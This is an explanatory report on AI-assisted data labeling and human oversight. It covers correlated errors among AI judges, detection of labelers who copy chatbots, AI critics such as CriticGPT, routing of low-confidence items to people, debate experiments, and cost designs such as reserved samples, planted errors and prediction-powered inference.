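The AI models tested in Kohli's (2026) *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* shared more errors than people do. Nine models from seven model families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. The models agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. On this and two related tasks, Kohli estimates that groups of ten people would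 have been worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

Giving the same models more varied instructions may add little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested AI judges on product data, built 21 judges from several models and prompts, and together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

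Labelers who secretly use different chatbots could bring these shared errors into what looks like a varied set of human labels. More sophisticated voting probably wouldn't remove them. Kohli tried weighting the models by their accuracy and using a standard statistical method to estimate each one's error rates. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

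However, the effective number does not measure how accurate each judge is, so choosing the panel with the higher number can produce worse labels. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading models from different companies and found that they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of items, while that of a more varied panel of 11, equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, was right on 91.5%.

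The effective number is more useful for judging how certain a result is. Hossain and colleagues used ten AI judges to compare two sets of answers. In up to 28% of their comparisons, treating every vote as separate evidence made a difference look statistically significant when it wasn't. Counting each item once, however many judges voted on it, avoids this error. The same precaution would help a developer whose labelers may have copied from a common source.

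### When people and AI find the same items hard

The example so far assumes that people and the chatbot make unrelated errors. In practice, a vague instruction or an ambiguous sentence can confuse both. Nakamura and colleagues found that, in the seven studies where the PhD students agreed most, the AI models matched one student's label about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed with each other, but only 66% of the time when those two disagreed.

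Suppose that 20 of every 100 items are hard. People and the chatbot both label 60% of the hard items correctly, but on easy items people are right 85% of the time and the chatbot 97.5%. Overall accuracy is still 80% for people and 90% for the chatbot, but eight of the chatbot's ten errors are now on hard items.

| | Unaided | Copying half the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement between two labelers | 70% | 81% |
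| Effective number of five labelers | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Majority of five right, all items | 91.5% | 91.0% |
| Majority of five right where the chatbot is wrong | 74.1% | 20.3% |

Even unaided labelers now catch fewer of the chatbot's errors, because many of those errors are on items they also find hard. Their majority vote corrects 74.1% of the errors instead of 94.2%. Copying reduces this to 20.3% but lowers overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would be even less likely to notice the damage.

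Copying is also harder to prove when labelers find the same items difficult. The unaided labelers in this example have correlated errors (*r* is about 0.06) even though none of them copied, so an investigator who treated every correlation as evidence of cheating would accuse honest people.

Nakamura and colleagues also argue from their results that when an AI and a person disagree, developers shouldn't automatically assume the person is right, because the text may have more than one reasonable reading. This is a good reason not to treat every human label as the truth. But agreeing with people as often as they agree with each other doesn't make an AI a substitute for them when the purpose is to find the AI's mistakes.

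### Scoring what labelers add to the AI's answers

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting copied labels without knowing the right answers. The method builds on peer prediction, which scores people by how well their answers match those of others who saw the same items. Ordinary peer prediction fails when people copy from a common source, so the new method scores only the agreement that an AI's answers can't explain.

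The developer has an AI answer the items, then groups them by its answer. Within each group, the method measures how often a labeler agrees with a colleague about the same item, then subtracts how often the labeler's answer to one item matches the colleague's answer to a different item. If the labeler has looked at the items, the two should agree more often about the same item than about different ones. If the labeler has copied the AI, all their answers within a group are identical, so they match the colleague's equally often in both cases and the difference averages zero.

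The table applies this to the original chatbot example, with an unaided colleague. It assumes the developer's copy of the chatbot gives exactly the same answers as the labeler's. Scores are in percentage points.

| Labeler | Agreement, same item | Agreement, different items | Ordinary score | Agreement, different items in the same group | New score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Works unaided | 68% | 50% | 18 | 61.5% | 6.5 |
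| Copies half the time | 71% | 50% | 21 | 67.8% | 3.2 |
| Always copies | 74% | 50% | 24 | 74% | 0 |

The labeler who always copies the AI ranks first on the ordinary score and last on the new one. The new score measures what a labeler adds to the AI's answers, so someone who is right 90% of the time can still get zero. The differences in score are small, however. With one comparison per item, a labeler would have to complete about 370 items before the gap between the scores for working unaided and always copying reached twice the typical random error.

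### Does the method work?

Chatbots don't give identical answers every time, so two labelers who copy the same one may still agree in ways that the developer's sample doesn't capture. The method therefore assumes that, after accounting for the AI's sampled answers, two honest labelers have more in common than two copiers do, and more than a copier and an honest labeler do.

Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption with five language models, including GPT-4, on two sets of human labels. One contained 3,459 social media comments that people had judged hateful, offensive or toxic. The other contained 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers. The assumption generally held when the developer's sample came from the same model that the copiers used. The only exception was GPT-4 on the chatbot comparisons, where two runs had slightly more in common than two people did (0.256 compared with 0.225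 on the paper's measure). This is worrying because choosing between chatbot answers is a large part of what AI developers pay labelers to do.

The researchers then replaced some of the real labelers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied an AI on every item, while others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The results below give the chance that a randomly chosen original labeler scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The error-rate model, a standard method, estimates the right answers and each labeler's error rates together.

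| Labels and AI copied | Plain agreement | Error-rate model | Ordinary peer prediction | New method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Offensive comments, GPT-4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Chatbot comparisons, GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Chatbot comparisons, GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The new method was the most reliable across different mixtures of cheaters, though it wasn't always the best. On the chatbot comparisons where some labelers copied GPT-4, plain agreement, the error-rate model and ordinary peer prediction all fell below 0.5 in their worst cases, meaning they ranked cheaters above honest labelers. The new method stayed at 0.77 or higher in 90% of trials. It did so even though its assumption failed, probably because at most a fifth of the labelers copied GPT-4, so the method mostly compared each copier with labelers who hadn't. If most labelers copied GPT-4,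 the copiers might get the best scores.

In most cases, having the AI answer half of the items was enough to beat ordinary peer prediction, so the extra cost would be small. But at a score of 0.85, a cheater still outranks an honest labeler in 15% of pairs, which is too often to justify dismissing people on this evidence alone. Some of the original labelers may also have cheated, and nobody has published a test of the method on labelers known to have copied in real work.

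### What if labelers use a different model?

The method is weaker if labelers copy from a model that the developer hasn't sampled. Their answers then contain information that the developer's sample lacks, which the method can wrongly count as human judgement. Zhang and colleagues suggest sampling several models, calculating a labeler's score with each and keeping the lowest. This worked well when cheaters chose between two models and the developer had sampled both. A developer who didn't know which chatbots labelers used would have to guess which models to include and update the list as new ones came out.

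The researchers are less worried about cheaters who each use a different model, because their answers should have less in common and ordinary methods can flag them as outliers. But more recently, Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Labelers who copy from different leading models may therefore still agree on wrong answers. This similarity could also help the developer, since a sample from one leading model would account for part of what labelers copied from another.

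The mathematical guarantee covers labelers who copy or guess on some items and answer honestly on the rest, but not those who combine the chatbot's answer with their own, for example by answering "yes" if either they or the chatbot would. Zhang and colleagues consider such strategies too complicated to be common among people trying to save effort. But a conscientious labeler who asks a chatbot for a second opinion could produce a similar pattern.

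The method also assumes that human judgement is the standard to aim for. If an AI becomes much more accurate than the labelers, the agreement that remains among them after accounting for its answers may be mostly shared mistakes. The method would then give high scores to labelers who hold a popular misconception and low scores to those the AI had corrected.

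## When does AI assistance make human oversight better?

AI assistance improves oversight most clearly when it gives people evidence they can check, on items where they still judge more accurately than the AI. In most other experiments, people with AI assistance do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

### What unaided reviewers miss

One argument for AI assistance is that people overlook a lot without it. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt collection cases that creditors had won in a Los Angeles court. Debtors rarely respond to such claims, so court staff have to find any faults in them. Staff spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements against files that average 55 pages. They found that the court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases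 and awarded less in 10%, and that in 32% the creditor should have corrected its filing first.

Labelers who grade long or technical AI output face a similar task, and Wen and colleagues' time-limited judges accepted many wrong answers even though they were well paid. The AI may also judge better than the labelers do. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap in ability between AI systems and their overseers grows. They call methods that use AI to help people supervise such systems "amplified oversight".

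### CriticGPT

OpenAI tested one such method on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that read a question and an answer and wrote comments on the answer's faults.

To train a critic, the researchers needed code with known faults, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then compared and rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

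Contractors without AI help took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on natural errors, which earlier labelers had found in ChatGPT's code.

In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit them. They often kept or deleted comments but less often added new ones. Their critiques covered more of the serious problems than those of people working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, theirs contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints but were no more complete. The contractors mostly filtered the AI's output, which helps with false alarms but not with bugs the AI missed.

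McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated "flawless". Contractors who saw a critique found a serious problem in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when a second contractor reviewed flawless-rated answers without one. The gap suggests that ordinary review misses a lot, but it probably overstates how much. Contractors read critiques only for answers in which the critic had found a fault, and a persuasive critique could have led some contractors to mark down a good answer.

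The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the improved reviews, so they couldn't show that better bug-finding leads to a better model. They warned that critics might remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones.

### What happened to AI critics after 2024?

OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. The new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs. It also makes fewer comments, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. The researchers want to maximize

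**P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm**

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check, a false alarm wastes another 5, and a correct comment saves an hour. The comment is worth making if it has more than about a 15% chance of being correct. If a correct comment saves only 15 minutes, the chance has to exceed 50%. The same trade-off would apply to a critic for labelers, and a tool that lists every possible fault could take more labeler time than it saves.

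Programmers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments are useful, but programmers may also accept some bad ones, and Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk. The reviewer also uses the same underlying model as OpenAI's code-writing tool, so the two could share blind spots. To watch for this, the researchers compare how often programmers act on comments about AI-written code (46%) and human-written code (53%). They consider these rates similar.

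### Checking 1,918 sentences from Gemini

The Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues is the most detailed test of when assistance helps labelers. It used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers used the majority label as the answer key.

The AI fact-checker, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Labelers from Prolific, screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time without help. Taking the majority of about five labels per sentence raised this to 80.6% (the paper's appendix gives 84.7%), still below the AI's accuracy.

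The labelers were more useful on sentences the AI was unsure about. The researchers measured the AI's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed on a verdict, which ranged from 0.5 to 1 because there were only two possible verdicts. They sent a sentence to people if confidence was 0.62 or lower, so at most 20 of 33 valid runs agreed. On these 280 sentences, the labelers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

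Using the human labels for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%. People got about 30 more of the 280 right than the AI did, which is 1.6% of all 1,918 sentences. The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new data. However, a range of thresholds below 0.74 also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

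### Ten ways to show the AI's work

The researchers then asked whether the AI could help people with sentences it was itself unsure about. They assigned labelers to ten conditions, with different people in each:

- no assistance
- search results only
- search results with the quotes the AI had selected as evidence
- evidence and the AI's reasoning, in four versions: with neither its verdict nor its confidence, with one of them, or with both
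- the verdict without reasoning, either alone or with the confidence score
- a "debate" that set the AI's case for "accurate" beside its case for "inaccurate"

The table gives individual labelers' accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences in five of the conditions. The 45% figure can be calculated from the other two in its row.

| What labelers saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
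|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

Showing labelers the AI's reasoning along with its verdict helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. The explanation supports the verdict either way, and a labeler who can't tell good reasoning from bad will follow both. The way the researchers chose the explanation may have increased the harm from wrong verdicts. Among the runs that reached the majority verdict, they showed the one that scored highest on a model of human preferences, so when the verdict was wrong, labelers saw the most appealing available argument for it.

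Giving labelers evidence without a verdict was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). Labelers drew their own conclusions from word-for-word quotes from web pages, which could still be useful when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The result is less firm than it looks because the researchers compared nine forms of help with the same baseline. If none of them had worked and the nine tests were independent, at least one would have produced a result this strong about one time in five.

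Offering people a bonus of an hour's pay if they reached 80% accuracy raised unaided accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on sentences the AI got wrong, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them.

### When is a verdict worth showing?

The figures in the table show how the best display depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right on a share *a* of a group of items, and labelers respond as they did on the 280 sentences, their expected accuracy is

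**with evidence only: 79.3% × *a* + 64% × (1 − *a*)**

**with reasoning and a verdict: 86% × *a* + 45% × (1 − *a*)**

Showing labelers the AI's reasoning and verdict produces better labels than showing them evidence alone only when *a* is above about 74%. But once *a* exceeds about 76%, the AI's label is more accurate than that of a labeler who sees its verdict. Showing the verdict is therefore the best of the three options only when *a* is between about 74% and 76%.

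Routing makes evidence the better choice here because it selects items on which the AI does badly. A developer who tested both displays on a random sample of all the sentences could easily pick the wrong one. The calculation assumes one label per item, and people may respond differently to a verdict when the sentences are easier.

### Practice changed the result

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with a larger group, which included people from the earlier experiments, to collect several assisted labels per sentence. The majority label was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and combining these labels with the AI's gave 91.3% accuracy on the whole set.

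Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice. In a later wave of experiments, labelers from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all sentences without help, up from 75.1% at the start. Combining their unaided majority labels with the AI's gave 90.3% accuracy, compared with 90.5% when the labelers had evidence, so the assistance no longer made a meaningful difference.

Labelers who saw everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, now did worse than unaided labelers on the 280 sentences (70.0% compared with 74.1%). Their combined accuracy with the AI was 88.9%, slightly better than the AI alone but lower than the combined accuracy when labelers had no assistance. A developer who adopted this display when labelers were new to the task and never retested it would have been paying for worse labels.

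Evidence may still help skilled labelers. The assistant stayed the same while the people improved, and a better assistant might have found evidence they couldn't. Because labelers improve with practice, a developer has to keep comparing assisted labelers with unaided ones who have had similar practice.

### Where labeler time adds most

Routing saves money because it sends people to the items where the AI is most likely to be wrong. The approximate counts below come from the accuracy figures above.

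| Group | Sentences | AI errors | Share wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sent to people | 280 | 111 | 39.5% |
| AI's label accepted | 1,638 | 125 | 7.6% |
| All | 1,918 | 236 | 12.3% |

The AI is about five times as likely to be wrong on one of the 280 sentences as on one of the others. At $15 an hour and 25.2 labels an hour, collecting 5.5 unaided labels for every sentence would cost about $6,300 and give an accuracy of 80.6%. Labelers with evidence completed 14.8 labels an hour, so collecting 5.5 labels for each of the 280 sentences would cost about $1,600. The combined accuracy was 91.3%. These labels corrected a net 67 AI errors, at about $23 each.

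The difference between the two speeds doesn't measure how much the evidence slowed people down, because the unaided labelers worked on the whole set, including many easy sentences, while those with evidence saw only sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower. The ten conditions allow a fairer comparison, since everyone in them worked on the same low-confidence sentences. Every form of assistance increased the average time per sentence, and search results alone increased it most. In this study, assistance improved the labels, but the labor savings came from routing only low-confidence sentences to people.

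People never saw 125 of the AI's errors, more than half of the total, because the AI was confident in those labels. Even perfect labelers could therefore have raised the combined accuracy only to 93.5%. Replacing all the AI's confident labels with people's would have added more errors than it removed, because the majority vote of unaided labelers was right on about 82% of those 1,638 sentences and the AI on about 92%.

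The unseen errors are more serious if a developer uses the combined labels to test the same AI, because every confident answer would count as correct. If people labeled the other 280 perfectly, the AI's measured accuracy would be 94.2% instead of 87.7%. The copying model described earlier has the same effect, but here it happens without anyone breaking a rule.

### Can a developer trust the AI's confidence?

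Routing depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. That held for the Gemini sentences, but it can fail on other tasks. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested Jev, a cheap commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of labels and reports its confidence. On the median task, Jev was right on 81.5% of the items where its confidence was at least 0.9. When it labeled empathy in peer-support conversations, it was right on only 38.3% of such items, barely above the 37.1% base rate. A routing system would have accepted those labels without human review.

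Jev was still useful as a first step. When the researchers sent its low-confidence items to a larger model, the results were as good as or better than those of the larger model alone, at a quarter to half the cost. They recommend checking the confidence scores separately for each type of judgement before relying on them.

A developer can do this by having people label a random sample that includes items the AI is confident about. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, use such a sample to choose the routing thresholds. They estimate the error rate that each possible threshold would produce, add a margin for chance, and choose the cheapest threshold whose total stays below a set limit. One version of the total is

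**estimated error rate + *z* × *s* / √*m***

where *m* is the sample size, *s* is the standard deviation of the errors and *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Suppose the limit is 5% and the estimated error rate is 3%. If people have labeled 100 random items, the total is 5.8% and the threshold fails. With 500 items it is 4.3% and the threshold passes.

On a set of mathematics problems, this method cut labeling costs by 78.51% compared with using only experts, while keeping errors below 5%. But Zeng and colleagues assume the human labels are correct, which is a safer assumption for mathematics than for empathy. The guarantee on the overall error rate also applies only if future items resemble the sample, and it doesn't show which confident labels are wrong.

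Another option is to send an item to people when two models disagree. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) does this for historical documents and shows reviewers both answers so that they aren't anchored to only one. This can catch an error that one model makes with high confidence, but not an error that both share. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies often make the same errors.

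### When two AIs argue

Debate also shows people two opposing answers, with an AI system arguing for each, and a person decides between them. Debate didn't help in the Gemini study, but the AI there hadn't been trained to argue both sides, and labelers had to read twice as much text as in any other condition.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with better results. People chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, true or false, and their accuracy stayed at about 50%.

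The gain from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Judges who abandoned their first answer and tossed a coin would have reached 50%, which is about half of the reported gain. An accuracy of 57.6% on a two-way choice is also too low for most labeling. Taking a weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

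AI judges didn't benefit as consistently. When the models weren't told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues see such results as a reason to be cautious about replacing human judges with weaker AI models.

### When do people and AI beat the better of the two?

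Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in average performance with Hedges' *g*, which is expressed in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever performed better (*g* = −0.23).

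The outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One study in the review shows both patterns with the same design. In classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and people with AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and people with AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

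This fits the Gemini study well. The AI was better overall, but routing picked out sentences on which people were better, and the combination worked on those. The review also found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's explanations or confidence, the two features researchers had most often added to help people.

The same researchers updated the review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. The pattern was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, they did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, which matters for annotation because many labelers come from the same platforms.

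In the update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, unlike in 2024. The explanations may have persuaded people to follow an AI that is usually right, so this result doesn't show that people became better at catching its errors. AI agents did most of the work for the update, from finding papers to extracting numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

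### An exception in court files

The court study by Worledge and colleagues is a partial exception, because the AI's verdicts helped reviewers even though the AI was better than people. Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and each reviewed 12 debt cases. Half saw the AI's verdict on each requirement, with an explanation and links to the relevant passages in the file. This group was 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster than the others.

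On six of the seven requirements, students with the AI were also one to three points more accurate than the AI alone, though these differences could be due to chance. But labelers who responded to verdicts the way those in the Gemini study did would have scored well below an AI this accurate. The students relied on some wrong verdicts in cases that unaided students would have judged correctly, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes.

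The nature of the task probably explains much of the difference. If the AI gives the date of the last payment, a student can open the cited page and check it in seconds. Evidence against a claim about the world may be anywhere on the web, so a supporting quote doesn't prove the claim. The students' AI was also right in 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement, whereas the Gemini labelers saw AI verdicts only on sentences that were difficult for the AI.

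Most of the students' improvement came from rejecting fewer valid claims. The sample contained too few defective claims to show reliably whether the students also caught more defects. Catching more defects would matter more in a safety test, because a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm.

### Dividing the work

Both reviews suggest that people and AI may do better if each handles a different part of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 review tried a fixed division, too few for a clear result. In the 2026 review, dividing the work was associated with better performance, compared both with people alone and with whichever of people or AI did better alone. The studies differed in other ways too, so the division may not be the cause.

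*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to video captions of 200 to 400 words. Labelers first record visual facts that are easy to overlook, such as whether the camera shakes. An AI turns these into a draft, a labeler writes down what is wrong or missing, and the AI revises the text. The researchers report that this was faster and more accurate than having people edit captions by hand. Labelers record their first observations before they see the draft, so the AI can't influence those observations.

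The labor was expensive. Cen and colleagues selected the top 3% of more than 600 applicants, all with experience in fields such as filmmaking, and paid them for a month of training. Labelers earned bonuses for captions in which a reviewer found no errors, and reviewers earned bonuses for valid corrections.

The extra review appears to have been worthwhile. A model trained on critiques that had passed the review scored 18.2 for how closely its captions matched reference captions, compared with 14.8 for one trained on critiques that hadn't and 12.7 for one trained on critiques written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the reference captions came from the same human process as the human critiques, which gave those critiques an advantage.

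## What does it cost to keep some labels independent?

A developer can correct 100,000 AI labels with about 1,500 human labels, for roughly $1,500, if people make those labels without AI. Keeping every label independent costs far more because labelers work more slowly without AI suggestions. Developers can also keep the suggestions and try to get labelers to check them better, by planting errors or choosing different labelers.

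The first two designs below reuse the prices from the earlier break-even example. At $15 an hour, a label costs 25 cents to make from scratch and about 12 cents if the labeler fully checks an AI suggestion. The AI is wrong on 10% of items.

### Answering before seeing the AI

The simplest way to prevent anchoring is to have labelers record their own answer before they see the AI's. Labelers did this in *WhoSaidIt*, a project the language-learning company Duolingo ran in 11 languages. To save money, Duolingo used one trained labeler per language, plus a senior expert who audited some items and kept the labeler's answer unless there was clear evidence against it. The researchers didn't compare this with showing the AI's answers first, so the results don't show how much anchoring this prevented.

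*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea in an experiment with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

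Together, these three delays significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a vendor might have to pay more to keep labelers who work this way. The delays also gave more help to people who enjoy demanding mental work.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer takes at least as long as working alone. If labelers are right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, they will disagree with it on 26% of items. If they spend 25 seconds reconsidering each of those, the average time rises from 60 to 66.5 seconds, and the label costs about 28 cents, more than twice the price of a full check.

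For 3 cents more than an unassisted label, the developer gets two answers per item, one from before the labeler sees the AI's answer and one from after. Comparing them shows how often labelers change their minds. The developer has to store both, because if a labeler always switches to the AI's answer, the final labels are no more independent than copies. Labelers who know the AI's answer is coming may click anything the first time. A vendor could discourage this by scoring only the first answers to gold questions.

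### Reserving a random share

A cheaper option is to withhold suggestions on a small share of items. Fully checking suggestions on 10,000 items costs about $1,230. Labeling 500 of those items from scratch adds about $64, or 5%.

The developer should choose the reserved items at random. Duolingo's researchers couldn't relabel all of their roughly 195,000 texts, so they picked about two texts on which an AI disagreed with the old labels for every one on which it agreed. This was a good way to find mistakes, but the researchers warn that the sample is biased. A developer who estimated the AI's error rate from such a sample would get too high a figure unless they corrected for the selection. Sampling only the items on which the AI has low confidence would cause the same problem.

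Reserved items can also reveal the effect of suggestions. In the example, unaided labelers agree with the AI on 74% of items, and labelers who copy it half the time agree on 87%. With 100 reserved items, the 74% estimate has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 13-point gap would usually be visible. The gap would show that suggestions changed the labels, but not whether the labels improved. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used unaided labels for this comparison. At the reported speed and pay, 1,000 of these labels, five for each of the 200 New York quotes, would have cost about $180 before fees.

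Labelers on a piece rate need more money for reserved items. At 12 cents each, items that take a minute pay about $7 an hour, which gives labelers a strong reason to rush or use a chatbot. They may also get bored. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people who had worked with AI were less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone. A vendor could avoid the switch by giving the reserved items to people who never see suggestions, but then differences between the two groups of labelers could be mistaken for effects of the AI.

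### Planting wrong suggestions

A vendor can keep the suggestions and give labelers a better reason to check them by inserting some wrong ones. Each planted error is a gold question shown with a wrong suggestion. Since the vendor knows where the errors are, it can check whether labelers caught each one at almost no cost.

Under the ordinary audits described earlier, checking a suggestion was worth 4.5 cents to a labeler and cost 15 cents of time. If 5% of items carry a planted error, labelers who check notice 90% of them, and each miss costs $20, checking is worth 0.05 × 0.9 × $20, or 90 cents. That is far more than necessary, and it would be harsh on careful people. At 120 items an hour, someone who checks everything would still miss a planted error every 100 minutes and lose an average of $12 of the $18 they earn each hour. A smaller penalty or fewer planted errors would be enough:

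| Items with a planted error | Penalty per miss | Value of checking one item | Careful labeler's average loss per hour |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | $20 | 90¢ | $12 |
| 5% | $3.33 | 15¢ | $2 |
| 0.83% | $20 | 15¢ | $2 |

In the last two rows, checking only breaks even, so a vendor would need to use slightly higher values. Planting errors on 5% of items costs the vendor about 0.75 cents per item in labeler time, because those items produce no new labels. Raising the ordinary audit rate until checking was worthwhile would have cost about 5 cents per label.

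People may not respond as these calculations predict. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, starting with three wrong suggestions didn't make people check the rest more carefully, but nobody lost money for missing an error. The 90% catch rate is also optimistic for difficult tasks, since labelers in that experiment caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the accounting rules. With planted errors that hard on 5% of items and a $20 penalty, they would lose an average of 69 cents per item while earning 15 cents. If the vendor planted only easy errors, labelers could learn to look for those and miss the AI's real mistakes.

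Planted errors also don't make a label independent, because the labeler still sees the suggestion first. A labeler who pastes each item into a second chatbot may catch most planted errors without thinking about them.

### Choosing different labelers

Selecting people who are skeptical of AI would cost very little. Beck and colleagues identified skeptics with a six-question survey. If the survey takes a minute, applicants are paid $15 an hour, and a vendor keeps the most skeptical third, screening costs 75 cents per recruit.

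The skeptics in that study were more accurate, but they didn't know their survey answers mattered. Applicants who learn that a vendor prefers skeptics can easily pretend to be skeptical. Skeptics' habit of rejecting correct suggestions would also do more harm with an AI that is usually right.

Beck and colleagues also recommend selecting a diverse group of labelers, though they didn't test mixed groups against uniform ones. Diversity helps if it makes labelers' errors less correlated. Five labelers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as 2.3 independent labelers. At a correlation of 0.15, they provide as much as 3.1. A developer who achieved that reduction could pay up to 37% more per label and still get at least as much information per dollar.

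But differences in background can also change what counts as a right answer. The Duolingo researchers point out that a mention of driving may suggest an adult speaker in one country but not in another, where teenagers can drive. Averaging such labels would hide a real difference between countries.

### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

A developer who needs an overall figure, such as a chatbot's error rate, doesn't need a human label for every item. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a large set of AI labels with a small random sample of trusted human labels. An AI labels everything, people label the sample, and the average difference between the two corrects the AI's result:

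**estimate = AI average on the large set + average of (human label − AI label) on the sample**

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new chatbot's answers to the old one's. An AI judge compares 100,000 pairs of answers and picks the new chatbot's in 55%. People then judge a random 1,500 of these pairs and disagree with the AI on 225, or 15%. In 150 of those the AI picked the new chatbot and the person picked the old one, and in the other 75 it was the reverse. People therefore picked the new chatbot 75 fewer times than the AI did, which is 5% of the 1,500 pairs. Subtracting 5 percentage points from 55% gives a corrected estimate of 50%, meaning people prefer each chatbot equally often.

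The 95% margin of error is

**1.96 × √(variance of the differences / *n* + variance of the AI labels / *N*)**

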